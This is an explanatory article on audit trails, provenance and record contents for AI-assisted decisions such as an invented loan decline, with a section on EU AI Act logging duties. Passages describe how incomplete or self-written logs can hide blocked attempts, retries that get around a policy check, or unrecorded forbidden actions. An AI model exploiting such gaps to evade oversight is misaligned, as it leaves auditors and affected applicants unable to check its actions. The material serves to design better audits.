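# Provenance and source citations in audits of AI decisions

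## What is an audit trail for an AI decision?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone outside a system can reconstruct and check a decision. Companies and public bodies now let AI systems make or recommend decisions about credit, medical care and jobs. An auditor of such a decision needs to know which facts the system used, which policy applied, how the system got from the facts to the result, and who was responsible. Many of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The model's answer depends on its instructions, the documents it is given and its settings, all of which can change from week to week while the model keeps the same name.

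In an invented example, a bank's AI assistant recommends declining a loan. The applicant has 115,000 of cash flow and 100,000 of debt payments, so the debt-service ratio (cash flow divided by debt payments) is 1.15. Version 7 of the bank's credit policy, which is in force, requires 1.20, so the applicant fails. An unapproved draft of version 8 would require only 1.10, which the applicant would meet.

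An auditor would want to know where the 115,000 came from and whether it was current, whether the assistant applied version 7, whether the ratio came from a calculator or only from the model's text, and whether a loan officer looked at the recommendation before the bank acted on it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such questions to three: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

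An assistant like the bank's typically uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the bank's documents and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the bank's standing instructions and the applicant's file. The model may also call tools, such as a calculator or a database query, and read the results. It then uses all this to write a recommendation, which a person or another program acts on.

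### Why a saved conversation cannot settle the matter

Suppose the bank keeps only the prompt, which requests an assessment, and the answer, in which the assistant recommends a decline because a ratio of 1.15 is below the minimum. The answer doesn't state what the minimum is. The decline suggests a threshold of 1.20 rather than 1.10, but only because the ratio falls between the two. At 1.05 both versions lead to a decline, and at 1.25 both lead to approval, so the saved answer could read the same whichever document the assistant had applied.

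Even if the answer named version 7, that would be weak evidence that the model had used it. The model would have written that reference itself, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may cite a passage it did not use. The conversation also doesn't show whether the cash-flow figure came from audited accounts, the applicant's own form or a query that returned last year's numbers.

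A record can also omit whole attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an assistant sends an email, but the record doesn't show that a policy check blocked the first draft and a person approved the second. Without those events, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the rule. At the bank, an employee who disliked the first recommendation could run the request again and save only the second.

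An audit trail also covers the circumstances of the conversation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was in use at the time, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads.

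The platforms on which companies build such assistants don't fill the gap by default either. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 47 of them, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models and agents (models that carry out tasks through tools). A useful default record would identify the model version, instructions, tool definitions and retrieval settings together, with a digital fingerprint that changes whenever any of them changes. Azarang found no platform that documents such a record. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms assign version numbers, but a version number can stay the same while what it labels changes. The survey covers what vendors document as standard, so a bank can do better by building its own records. If it relies on the defaults, it probably cannot show exactly what configuration produced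 its decision to decline.

Ojewale and colleagues define the audit trail of a language model as a "chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions" that links technical choices to the people who own and approve them. The events range from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. Nian and colleagues object that this record follows the life of the model but misses the individual run, with its tool calls, retries and approvals. The objection seems right for the loan, but it is a reason to add to the record rather than replace it. A record of the run shows which policy text the assistant retrieved, but only the longer history shows who decided that the assistant should have access to drafts.

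### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened from that evidence. A bank can have an auditable assistant that nobody audits, or pay for an audit that reaches no conclusion because the assistant left too little evidence.

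The same authors claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Given their definitions this is close to true by construction, since they define auditability as whatever evidence makes accountability possible. Their account of how a missing piece of evidence defeats an audit has more content. Take a rule π that a machine could check against a record L. The check has three possible results:

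π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥}

The symbol ⊥ means that the record does not allow a decision either way. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant steps in the record, the outcome is ⊥ however many events the record holds. Suppose the bank's rule is that the assistant must apply the policy version in force on the day of the decision. If the log contains every search, tool call and word of output but no policy version, the rule is undecidable for this loan and every other loan in the log. The paper acknowledges that this finding is not deep, but it means that a bank has to choose what to record before it knows which decision someone will dispute. The finding covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, which excludes many important ones, such as a duty to treat applicants fairly.

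An audit may find that a component was at fault, such as a search tool that returned the wrong document when a bank assessed an application. But *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) holds that people and organisations are accountable for the fault, even when a machine under their control took the action. In this example, the bank is accountable to the applicant.

### Provenance, traceability, explanation and logs

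Provenance is the record of the data, documents, rules, models and people that produced an output. The standard account comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a decision back to its inputs and to the people responsible. If the bank stores the applicant's accounts in one system, the policy in another and the recommendation in a third, with no shared identifier, it holds most of the provenance of its decision to decline the application but can trace very little of it.

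Traceability also comes in degrees. An international software standard that Azarang quotes defines it as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between things such as requirements and tests. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a wider scope that includes how and for what purpose people created a system, as well as how it worked. On that reading, the loan record should lead back to the bank's reasons for letting an assistant recommend declines at all.

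None of this makes a decision correct. A good record might clearly show a bad decision, such as the assistant applying the unapproved draft. Azarang reserves the word "justifiability" for the separate question of whether the evidence available at the time supported the step. That work is about releasing software, but the distinction also applies to loans.

An explanation gives a particular person reasons they can understand and act on. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) state that the provenance of a decision is not itself an explanation, since an applicant can do little with a graph of database entries. In their method, an engineer writes queries that extract the needed facts from the provenance, and software inserts them into prepared sentences. They decided against generative AI for this step because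 it can produce untrue statements. An auditor can check an explanation built this way against the record behind it, whereas an explanation written by the bank's model is another output that needs its own supporting evidence.

Ordinary system logs are the closest thing to an audit trail, and engineers may well confuse the two. A log lists events in the order they occurred. Say the bank's log shows a search that returned version 7, a search that returned the draft of version 8, and then a recommendation. The order does not establish that the recommendation rests on the later document, or on either. Wang and colleagues build this distinction into their own scheme, where timestamps show only the order of events and an explicit link is needed to show that one depends on another. They also found no mention of protection against later alteration in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed,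 so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. That is tolerable for an engineer fixing a fault in the employer's own software, but less so for an outside auditor.

### The loan decision as a graph

PROV, W3C's published model, supplies a vocabulary for the missing links. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a number or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents can be people, organisations or running software.

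In the loan case the entities are the cash-flow figure, the debt payments, the ratio, the two policy versions and the recommendation. Because an entity has fixed aspects, versions 7 and 8 are two entities and not one policy that changed. There are two activities, calculating the ratio and assessing the application. The agents are the assistant, the lending department and the bank. PROV then joins them with links like these:

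| PROV relation | In the invented loan case |
|---|---|
| Usage | The calculation used the figures 115,000 and 100,000 |
| Generation | The calculation generated the ratio 1.15; the assessment generated the recommendation |
| Derivation | The recommendation derives from the ratio, and the ratio from the two figures |
| Association, with a plan | The assistant carried out the assessment, with version 7 as its plan |
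| Revision | The draft of version 8 revises version 7 |
| Delegation | The assistant acted on behalf of the lending department, which acted on behalf of the bank |

In PROV, a plan is an entity that sets out the steps an agent intends to follow, and a credit policy fits that description well enough. An auditor can follow the links back from the recommendation to the figures, the policy and the bank.

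Derivation is the link that needs the most care. If the search returned both policy versions, the assessment used both, but the recommendation may derive from only one of them. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard does not define when a derivation holds, so someone has to establish it by other means. Wang and colleagues sort links by how they can be known. Software can log directly that an activity used a document. Someone has to read both the document and the conclusion to judge whether the document supports it. A claim that the document changed the conclusion is about what would have happened otherwise, which the bank could test by running the assessment again without the draft. Wang and colleagues regard links that rest only on the model's output, such as its own citations,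 as the weakest. A single graph of the loan will contain all these kinds of link, and a careful record labels each link with its kind.

The model also does not state how much responsibility each party in a delegation bears. In the standard's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way. An auditor could use the loan graph to find out whom to question, but people would have to decide how to apportion blame.

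PROV also treats a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own provenance, so the bank can record who wrote the statements and when. This matters if the assistant's supplier wrote the log the bank now relies on.

Using such graphs for audits is not new. W3C gives the example of a record it could keep so that auditors can check whether its documents went through the proper requests before publication. Huynh and colleagues modelled a case in which a bank draws on a credit agency's report and rejects a credit-card application, and they generated explanations for the applicant from the graph. They used simulated decisions because their partner agency could not share personal data. Their work shows that engineers can build such a record for a credit decision, but how well one would work in a bank's daily business remains an open question.

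### Where "decision provenance" comes from

Singh and colleagues proposed the term "decision provenance" in 2018. It means using provenance methods to expose the whole pipeline around a decision: what fed into it, what the decision was, and what followed from it elsewhere. Research on accountable algorithms had concentrated on whether the model making the decision was fair and interpretable. Singh and colleagues argued that this leaves out most of the system. Data pass through many components, which different organisations may run, and visibility usually ends once the data cross a technical or organisational boundary.

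Suppose the 115,000 in the loan example came from an outside accounting service that had dropped a month of income. The assistant calculated correctly and applied the right policy, so even a thorough inspection of the model would find nothing wrong. Only a record that traces the figure back to the accounting service would reveal the error. The error may also affect another lender's decision if the bank reports the decline to a credit agency and that lender reads the report.

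Singh and colleagues present this as a complement to inspecting models. An auditor uses the pipeline to find where to look, then examines a model if the trail leads to one. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial, but later work supports the concern behind it. The social media company X published much of the code that selects posts for its users, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the decisions in that code back from the timeline to their sources. They reached 13 dead ends, which were models, services, label lists and settings that the running code depends on but the release omits. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. This evidence comes from one voluntary release by one company, but there is no obvious reason why a lender's code would reveal more about a particular loan.

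Getting the records is the harder part of the proposal. Singh and colleagues distinguish records that an application's programmers choose to write, which contain only what the programmers thought of, from records that the underlying platform captures as data move, which miss less but grow very large. Either kind may contain evidence that harms the organisation keeping it, which gives the organisation a motive to keep poor records. Some of what an auditor wants also never moves as data. If a loan officer had doubts about the 1.15 but let the decline stand, the platform can capture the reason only if the officer writes it down.

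## What must a complete record contain?

An audit of the invented loan has to end in a finding, and the finding determines what the record must contain. A log that lets an engineer repair a crashed program may be useless to someone asking whether the bank followed its own credit policy. Nian and colleagues therefore work backwards from the verdict an auditor wants to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

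Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is whatever protects the record against unnoticed changes. A verdict on the loan might be that the assistant recommended a decline (s) on its second attempt (c), in compliance with version 7 of the credit policy (ν), on behalf of the lending department and with a loan officer's approval (r), according to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace (σ).

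Each slot has a matching condition. The record must let an auditor recover the action (action recoverability) and the phases of the run around it (lifecycle coverage), test the rule mechanically (policy checkability), and trace the action back to whoever started it (responsibility attribution). It must also have some protection against alteration (evidence integrity). A record can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. For example, a log may list every tool call but omit approvals, or meet every other condition but sit in a database that any administrator can edit.

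Nian and colleagues argue that the list needs no sixth condition. They treat promptness as part of policy checking, and privacy as a limit on how a bank collects evidence rather than as evidence itself. Their argument is informal, and it assumes that the audit is about compliance. An applicant who wants to contest the decline needs some things that a compliance verdict leaves out.

### Measuring coverage

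The same paper defines measures for these conditions, and a longer version of the invented example illustrates them. Suppose the loan run contained eight actions that matter to the bank's policies: a query for the cash flow, a query for the debt payments, a search for the credit policy, a call to the calculator, a first recommendation, a second recommendation, the loan officer's approval, and the letter to the applicant. The assistant first recommended approving the loan because it compared 1.15 with the 1.10 in the draft of version 8. A policy check blocked that recommendation, and the assistant then applied version 7 and recommended declining the loan.

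The bank's log omits the first recommendation and the officer's approval. It records the tool's name and the time for each of the two database queries, but not the request or the result.

Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the record. Here it is 6/8, or 0.75. Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that survive, averaged over the actions that left a trace. The two queries each keep two of their four fields and the other four actions keep everything, so fidelity is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6, or about 0.83. An auditor has to read the two numbers together, because if the bank deleted both poorly recorded queries, fidelity would rise to 1 while coverage fell to 0.5.

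Lifecycle coverage is the fraction of a run's phases that count as observed. This run has five phases: gathering the facts (four actions), the first attempt, the retry, the human review, and the notice to the applicant. A phase counts as observed only if an auditor can infer both that it happened and what kind of phase it was. The log omits the first attempt and the human review. It contains the second recommendation, but without the first, nobody can tell that this was a retry, so the retry is also unobserved. Lifecycle coverage is therefore 2/5, or 0.4. A companion measure, gap burden, is the total length of the unobserved phases, which is three steps here. It distinguishes a log that misses one brief phase from a log that misses one phase of a thousand steps.

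The last measure is the share of rules that an auditor can check from the record. Say the bank has four rules: the assistant must apply the policy version in force, it must call the calculator before recommending, an officer must approve a decline before the letter goes out, and the cash-flow figure must be less than a year old. An auditor can check only the calculator rule from the log. The log shows that the search returned both policy versions but not which one the assistant applied, and it contains no approval and no date for the figure. The share is therefore one-quarter, even though the log covers three-quarters of the actions.

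Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when gap burden is at or below a maximum that the organisation sets and each of the other measures, along with one for attribution and one for integrity, reaches a minimum. A good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad result on another. They give no guidance on where to set these limits and have not yet used the scheme for a complete audit of a deployed system.

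More basically, the calculations above assume that someone knows what really happened. An auditor who has only the log sees six actions and would compute a coverage of 6/6. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that an auditor who reads only records written by the audited party can never establish that every action complied, because those records would look the same if one forbidden action had gone unrecorded. In Zhao's constructed example, a correctly signed log lists three outgoing emails, while the mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four.

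Measuring coverage therefore requires a second record of the same events, kept by a separate system. The bank could check the logged lookups against the database server's own list of queries, and the officer's logged actions against the loan system's approval records. Without a second record, the bank can use the measures only in tests where it has planted the events and knows what the log should contain.

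### Why one missing field defeats a rule

The share of decidable policies is low because a rule is undecidable (⊥) when the record L lacks a field that the rule needs. Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let Fπ be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let Sπ be the steps of the run whose records could help decide it. If Sπ is not empty and some field in Fπ is absent from the record of every step in Sπ, then π(L) = ⊥, because deciding π requires every field in Fπ and the combined records of those steps still lack one.

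Logging more events in the same format does not help, because each has the same gap. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a finding of fact about events needs a type for each event and a relation between them, and that the gap is usually a lack of one or both. The bank's log may record that the assistant opened a document but not classify it as an "unapproved draft" or link it to the recommendation. Janssen predicts that more logging without types and relations will bring diminishing returns, and has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would answer the same questions from a plain log, a log with provenance links, and a log with both links and types. Janssen has not reported results, so the argument currently rests on definitions and a few constructed cases.

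The proposition is also a little too strong. Suppose a compound rule requires the assistant to apply the version in force and an officer to approve the decline. If the loan system proves that no officer approved it, the bank broke the rule whichever version the assistant applied. But under the proposition, the rule is undecidable because a needed field is missing. Writing compound rules as separate rules fixes this. Zhao's later scheme avoids the problem because one proven exception is enough to contradict a claim, while supporting the claim takes evidence about every action it covers.

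A missing field does not prove that a rule was broken. In Zhao's example, a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records, but someone may well have given the approvals. The auditor should report that the rule is undecidable for that hour and list the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

### The loan record, field by field

The table shows a complete record for the invented loan. For each field, the right-hand column gives the question an auditor could no longer answer if only that field were missing.

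| Field | What the bank records | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and times | One decision number on every entry; the time of each step | Which entries belong to this loan, and in what order did things happen? |
| Inputs and their sources | Cash flow of 115,000 from last year's audited accounts; debt payments of 100,000 from the loan ledger; a stored copy of each | Were the figures correct and current? |
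| Retrieved passages | The ratio rule from version 7 and from the draft of version 8, as the assistant received them | What text did the assistant have in front of it? |
| Policy version applied | Version 7, in force on the day | Did the assistant apply the right rule? |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model release, its settings and the standing instructions | Which other decisions came from the same configuration? |
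| Tool calls | Two database queries, one search and one calculation, each with its request and result | Did the figures come from the bank's systems or only from the model's text? |
| Calculation | 115,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.15, and 1.15 is below 1.20 | Did the assistant use the right ratio and the right comparison? |
| Reasoning summary | The assistant's stated reason for the decline, labelled as the model's own text | What reason did the assistant give at the time? |
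| Blocked and repeated attempts | Attempt 1: approve, under the draft, blocked by the policy check. Attempt 2: decline | Was this a clean run or a retry? |
| Human review | The officer's identity and authority, the screen the officer saw, the action, the reason and the time | Did a person with the power to overrule the assistant decide, and on what information? |
| Outcome | The decline, with the date and text of the letter | Did the bank act on the recommendation? |

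Some rows matter more than others. If the calculation is missing, an auditor can still divide one figure by the other, and loses only the evidence that the assistant used the result. Without the model version, an auditor can still check this decision, but the bank cannot find the other applicants affected by the same fault. The reasoning summary is probably the least important row, because the model wrote it and most of its facts appear in the other rows.

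The table includes stored copies because links to live data can change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against pointing to the "current" state of something, since that state will have changed by the time anyone reviews it. The book is about software repositories, but a link to the applicant's live account has the same defect. The book also notes that a viewer that hides retries to make a log easier to read may remove the evidence in dispute. If the loan record hid the first attempt, nobody would learn that the assistant had relied on an unapproved draft, and the bank would have no reason to remove that draft from the search index.

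A complete record must show what a human reviewer did and why, not only that a review took place. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives an example record that lists a review as numbered events. The reviewer rejects one of the system's arguments, adds another with a reference to the evidence, and then authorises the result, giving a reason each time. A loan officer's entry could take the same form.

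Zhao adds that a click on "confirm" in the assistant's own interface shows only that the interface registered a click. Showing authorisation requires a separate system's record that a signed-in person approved this particular action. Even that record does not establish what the officer understood. Janssen points out that to find that a human could have intervened, an auditor needs to know that the person had the authority and the time to do so. If the letter went out two seconds after the recommendation, the officer's name on the record is little evidence that the officer could have intervened.

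Experiments on fault-finding give some support for the removal test. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial workflows in which one component picked the wrong reference and a later step updated the wrong record. They asked five language models to find the step where the fault began. With full logs, the models succeeded in 40% to 100% of cases. When Zhu and Pu removed each component's choice of reference from the logs, all five models fell to 0%. When the logs kept only the fields of two common tracing conventions, the models still detected almost every failure but found the step where it began in almost none.

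Part of the fall to zero comes from the design. The faults came in pairs that look identical without the decision content, so no reader could have placed more than half of them correctly. But removing the tool inputs and state changes left four of the five models at least as accurate as before, which is a reason to doubt that a longer log is always better.

Inputs also matter when failures occur naturally. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined 184 failures of systems made of several models, whose logs held only the models' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the faulty step. A bank that saves the assistant's answer but not the passages the assistant received has the same gap in its records.

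In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) reports that a record with policy versions, context and rejected alternatives was enough to answer all six audit questions, while an ordinary log of permit-or-deny decisions was enough to answer two. Chernov chose both the questions and the contents of the record, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The rejected alternatives in a record can also be unreliable. If the assistant never considered a smaller loan, a model asked afterwards why the assistant rejected one will invent a reason.

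Other papers give similar lists. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed published log formats and found none that combined a decision's context, logic, links to other systems, quality indicators, human overrides and timing. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a schema built on those six groups. The loan table has no row for quality indicators, such as a note that the accounts were eleven months old and therefore close to the limit.

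A larger omission appears in Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, which is also the source of the removal test. Brandes does not start from a compliance verdict. He asks what a reader must be able to do with a record: explain the decision, know its limits, derive it again, and challenge it. Ten questions follow, and most of them match rows in the table. Three do not:

- what the decision does not establish
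- what has to stay true for it to hold
- where, and on what grounds, someone can challenge it

For the loan, the answers might be that the decline does not establish that the applicant is a poor risk under any other lender's policy, that it depends on the accounts being accurate, and that the applicant can send corrected accounts to the lending department. An auditor checking compliance could do without these entries, but the applicant needs them, as does a second lender who sees the decline in a credit report and might read too much into it. Brandes does not claim that his ten questions are the only way to divide up the subject, and nobody has yet tested whether readers do better with such records.

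### What a machine can check

Once a bank has chosen the fields, software can check every record for them. Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, store the evidence for a decision as a graph and test it with the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a W3C standard for stating what such a graph must contain. Each rule, called a shape, sets conditions on a class of node. A shape for the loan could require every recommendation to link to exactly one policy version, and that version to have the status "in force". Shapes can also do arithmetic. One of Sharma and Kunkel's compares the computing time that a scheduler gave two groups. With 120 and 110 hours, the disparity is 10/120, or 0.083, which is within their limit of 0.20. A similar shape could recompute the 1.15.

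People write and approve the obligations, and a compiler turns them into shapes using fixed rules. The bank groups the shapes into profiles, so it can change what it requires without changing the assistant. Sharma and Kunkel ran 24 validations with two prototypes. In one of them, a record without an explanation passed the accountability profile but failed the fairness profile. A record with no link to the model passed the fairness profile but failed the accountability profile, and both records failed the combined profile.

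This shows that the mechanism works on cases its designers wrote by hand, all about scheduling computing time. They mention credit scoring only as future work. They also report that a shape tests only nodes of the class it targets. If the bank's software labels a node "Advice" and the shape targets "Recommendation", the record passes without that node being tested.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, moves the check to the point where a claim enters the record. A language model drafts the argument for a decision as a graph of claims, and fixed rules accept or reject it:

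1. Every claim needs evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
2. The evidence must come from an authorised source.
3. All mandatory steps must be present.
4. Claims may not contradict each other without saying so.
5. Everything the model wrote must carry the model version, the prompt version, the set of retrieved documents and any human edits.

The second rule would have stopped the loan assistant's first attempt, since a draft policy is not an authorised source for a minimum of 1.10. Moghaddam presents a design with worked examples but no measurements. The arc42 project, which deals with documenting software architecture, gives a similar requirement for lending systems. Under this requirement, if any factor in the explanation cannot be traced to data recorded at the time, the system may not issue a final decision and must pass the application to a person.

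Brandes tested the limits of such checks on his own published format for decision records. He emptied every field as far as the format allowed, and the record still passed validation, even though it contained no claim, rule, reason or way to challenge the decision. Stricter checks caught the blanks but could not detect false information. In another test, he changed a dissenting vote to agreement, and the record passed every check he had.

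Brandes therefore distinguishes four properties. Conformance is what software can verify. Adequacy is whether the entries are specific enough to use, which a reader must judge. Fidelity is whether the entries are true, and checking it requires evidence from outside the record. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A truthful record of a wrong decision is still useful because it lets an auditor find the error.

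A record can have a field for an explanation without containing one. Brandes examined 25 public statements from online platforms giving their reasons for restricting content. The form has a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule, yet 18 statements had no free text that gave this explanation. One platform had filled a required field with the French word for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked. Still, a bank that counts filled fields should expect some of them to lack the required information.

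### Should the contents vary with the stakes?

Few decisions need a record as detailed as the loan table. Suggesting a meeting time does not require eleven fields of evidence, and detailed logs cost money and can leak personal data. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, accepts this and sets out four tiers in its *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*.

| Tier | Recommended for | What the organisation keeps |
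|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low stakes with human oversight, or cases where a leak would do more harm than an audit would do good | Basic security logs and a written justification for keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, enough to reproduce what happened |
| 2 | Customer-facing or regulated decisions | Tier 1, plus reasoning that the model writes out before each tool call |
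| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | Tier 2, plus full context, tamper-evident logs and live monitoring |

At a minimum, the organisation must record its risk analysis and the tier it chose for each use. This is sensible because it lets an auditor dispute the choice itself. The loan seems to belong in tier 2 or 3, though the tier descriptions overlap. FINOS also warns that some suppliers hide their models' internal reasoning, and that a bank using such a model cannot fully reach tier 3.

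The tiers arguably add information in the wrong order. Tier 1 is supposed to record what happened but not why, and the guidance on recording the applicable policies is mainly for tiers 2 and 3. A bank at tier 1 could therefore lack the policy version, which takes only a few characters to store. Without it, an auditor cannot check the most important rule about the loan. Tier 2 adds generated reasoning, which takes far more resources and proves less. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) has a better order. Its minimal record for any event includes the actor, the time, and the policy's identifier and version. It requires capture of approvals, rejected approvals, privileged tool calls and policy exceptions, while capture of other events, such as repeated failures and departures from the normal workflow, depends on risk.

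Brandes offers a different test. He argues that an ordinary event log is enough when mechanically applying an agreed rule settles everything. On that view, a loan with a ratio of 0.60 might need no decision record, since it fails under both versions of the policy. The test works if ordinary code applies the rule, but it is riskier with a language model, which may apply the wrong document and still reach the right answer. The bank would discover this only from the fields it had decided not to keep.

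The stakes of a single decision are also hard to know in advance. A routine decline becomes important when the applicant complains or when a hundred similar ones turn up. This favours keeping easily stored identifiers for every decision and using the stakes to decide how much else to keep, such as full transcripts and written reasoning. Limiting what each reader can see can partly protect privacy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views of one record. An auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while an affected person would see only the action that concerns them, its claimed basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

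### Marking a field "not applicable"

If requirements vary, some fields will be empty for good reasons, but an auditor can't tell from a blank whether the reason is good. If the human-review field for the loan is empty, the bank's policy may allow automatic declines, the officer may have skipped the review, the bank may be withholding the officer's name, or a failed server may have lost the entry.

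HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, has a list of codes for why a value is absent. "Not applicable" means that no proper value exists. "Unknown" means that a value should exist but nobody has it, with narrower codes for cases where the source did not know, declined to answer or was never asked. "Masked" means that someone is withholding the value for privacy or security. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also calls for separating evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. A bank could adopt these codes almost unchanged and add one for entries it has lost.

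A record should state zero counts explicitly. If the assistant succeeded at the first attempt, the record should state one attempt and no blocks, rather than "not applicable" or a blank. Nian and colleagues concede that their lifecycle measure alone does not show whether a phase never happened or was not recorded, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

The code for inapplicable fields affects how complete a record appears. If completeness is the share of required fields that are present and pass a check, the calculation should exclude fields that do not apply. If one of eleven fields does not apply, one is missing and the rest pass, completeness is 9/10. Counting the inapplicable field as a failure would give 9/11 and penalise the bank for not holding a review that its policy did not require.

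Marking an item "not applicable" is an easy way to cheat, because it removes a possible failure. Nian and colleagues' formulas have the same weakness in extreme cases. They score coverage as 1 when a run contains no relevant actions or the bank has set no rules, because nothing is missing. So the assistant that produces the record should not decide what applies. The bank can write the conditions into the profile beforehand, for example that human review is inapplicable only to approvals below a stated amount. Software can then check each "not applicable" against the facts of the loan, and a decline marked "not applicable" for human review would fail.

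## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

Recording most rows of the loan record is good practice but not legally required. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to record AI decisions, but a credit system's log could omit the policy version, the retrieved passages and the calculation and still comply with the Act's logging article. US credit law has no specific rule for AI logs, but it requires lenders to give the real reasons for a denial, which is hard to do without some of those fields.

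### Which applicants does the AI Act cover?

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Point 5(b) of its Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) describes this category in the same terms.

Point 5(b) covers the assessment of the invented applicant's cash flow if the applicant is a consumer or a sole trader, but not if it is a limited company. A small company whose owner guarantees the loan is a harder case. If the assistant also assesses the owner's finances, it is probably assessing a natural person's creditworthiness, even though the company is the borrower.

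The category depends on the purpose of the system, not on the individual loan. A bank that uses one assistant for both companies and individuals therefore needs an assistant that can keep the required logs, whoever applies.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan assistant is both provider and deployer.

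### When the duties start

As of December 2026, none of the logging duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and many web pages still give that date. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Legislators said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text on EUR-Lex now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) confirms that the articles on logging, human oversight and log retention all move to these dates.

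Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches its assistant in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore remain outside the Act. It is unclear whether a new release of the underlying language model counts as a significant change, and the bank would need good records of its configurations to argue that it does not.

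### Article 12, clause by clause

Article 12(1), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must build a system that can write a log by itself, so notes that a loan officer types up afterwards don't meet the requirement. Other articles deal with keeping the log.

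The second paragraph sets the level of detail. Logging must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and must capture events relevant to three ends:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

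At the bank, a sudden rise in declines would be relevant to all three, and the assistant's use of an unapproved policy arguably would be too. But the provider decides which events are relevant, and the paragraph doesn't list any.

The third paragraph does list specific items to record, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Two of these items, the input and the human reviewer, also appear in the loan record. Since the legislators required them for biometric identification, they evidently chose not to require them for credit.

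Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a credit system to record source citations, policy references or reasoning steps. It also does not mention prompts, model versions, tool calls, calculations or a loan officer's reasons. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, also concludes that the Act prescribes no minimum log content for any Annex III system except those for remote biometric identification.

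The three purposes do not explicitly require a log to record which rules the assistant applied, although a bank can hardly monitor an assistant without knowing them. Mahale followed the cross-references and found that they concern whether the system as a whole presents a risk and how it performs over its lifetime. A provider could assess both from monthly approval rates and complaint counts and still be unable to tell whether the assistant applied version 7 of the rules or the draft of version 8 to this applicant. The text permits a fuller log, and a cautious provider may well keep one, but an auditor could not point to a clause that the thinner log breaks.

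The other documents the Act requires wouldn't show what the assistant's search returned for this loan either. The provider must describe the system's architecture, including how its software components feed into each other. That description would show that the assistant searches a policy index before it recommends anything, but not what it finds.

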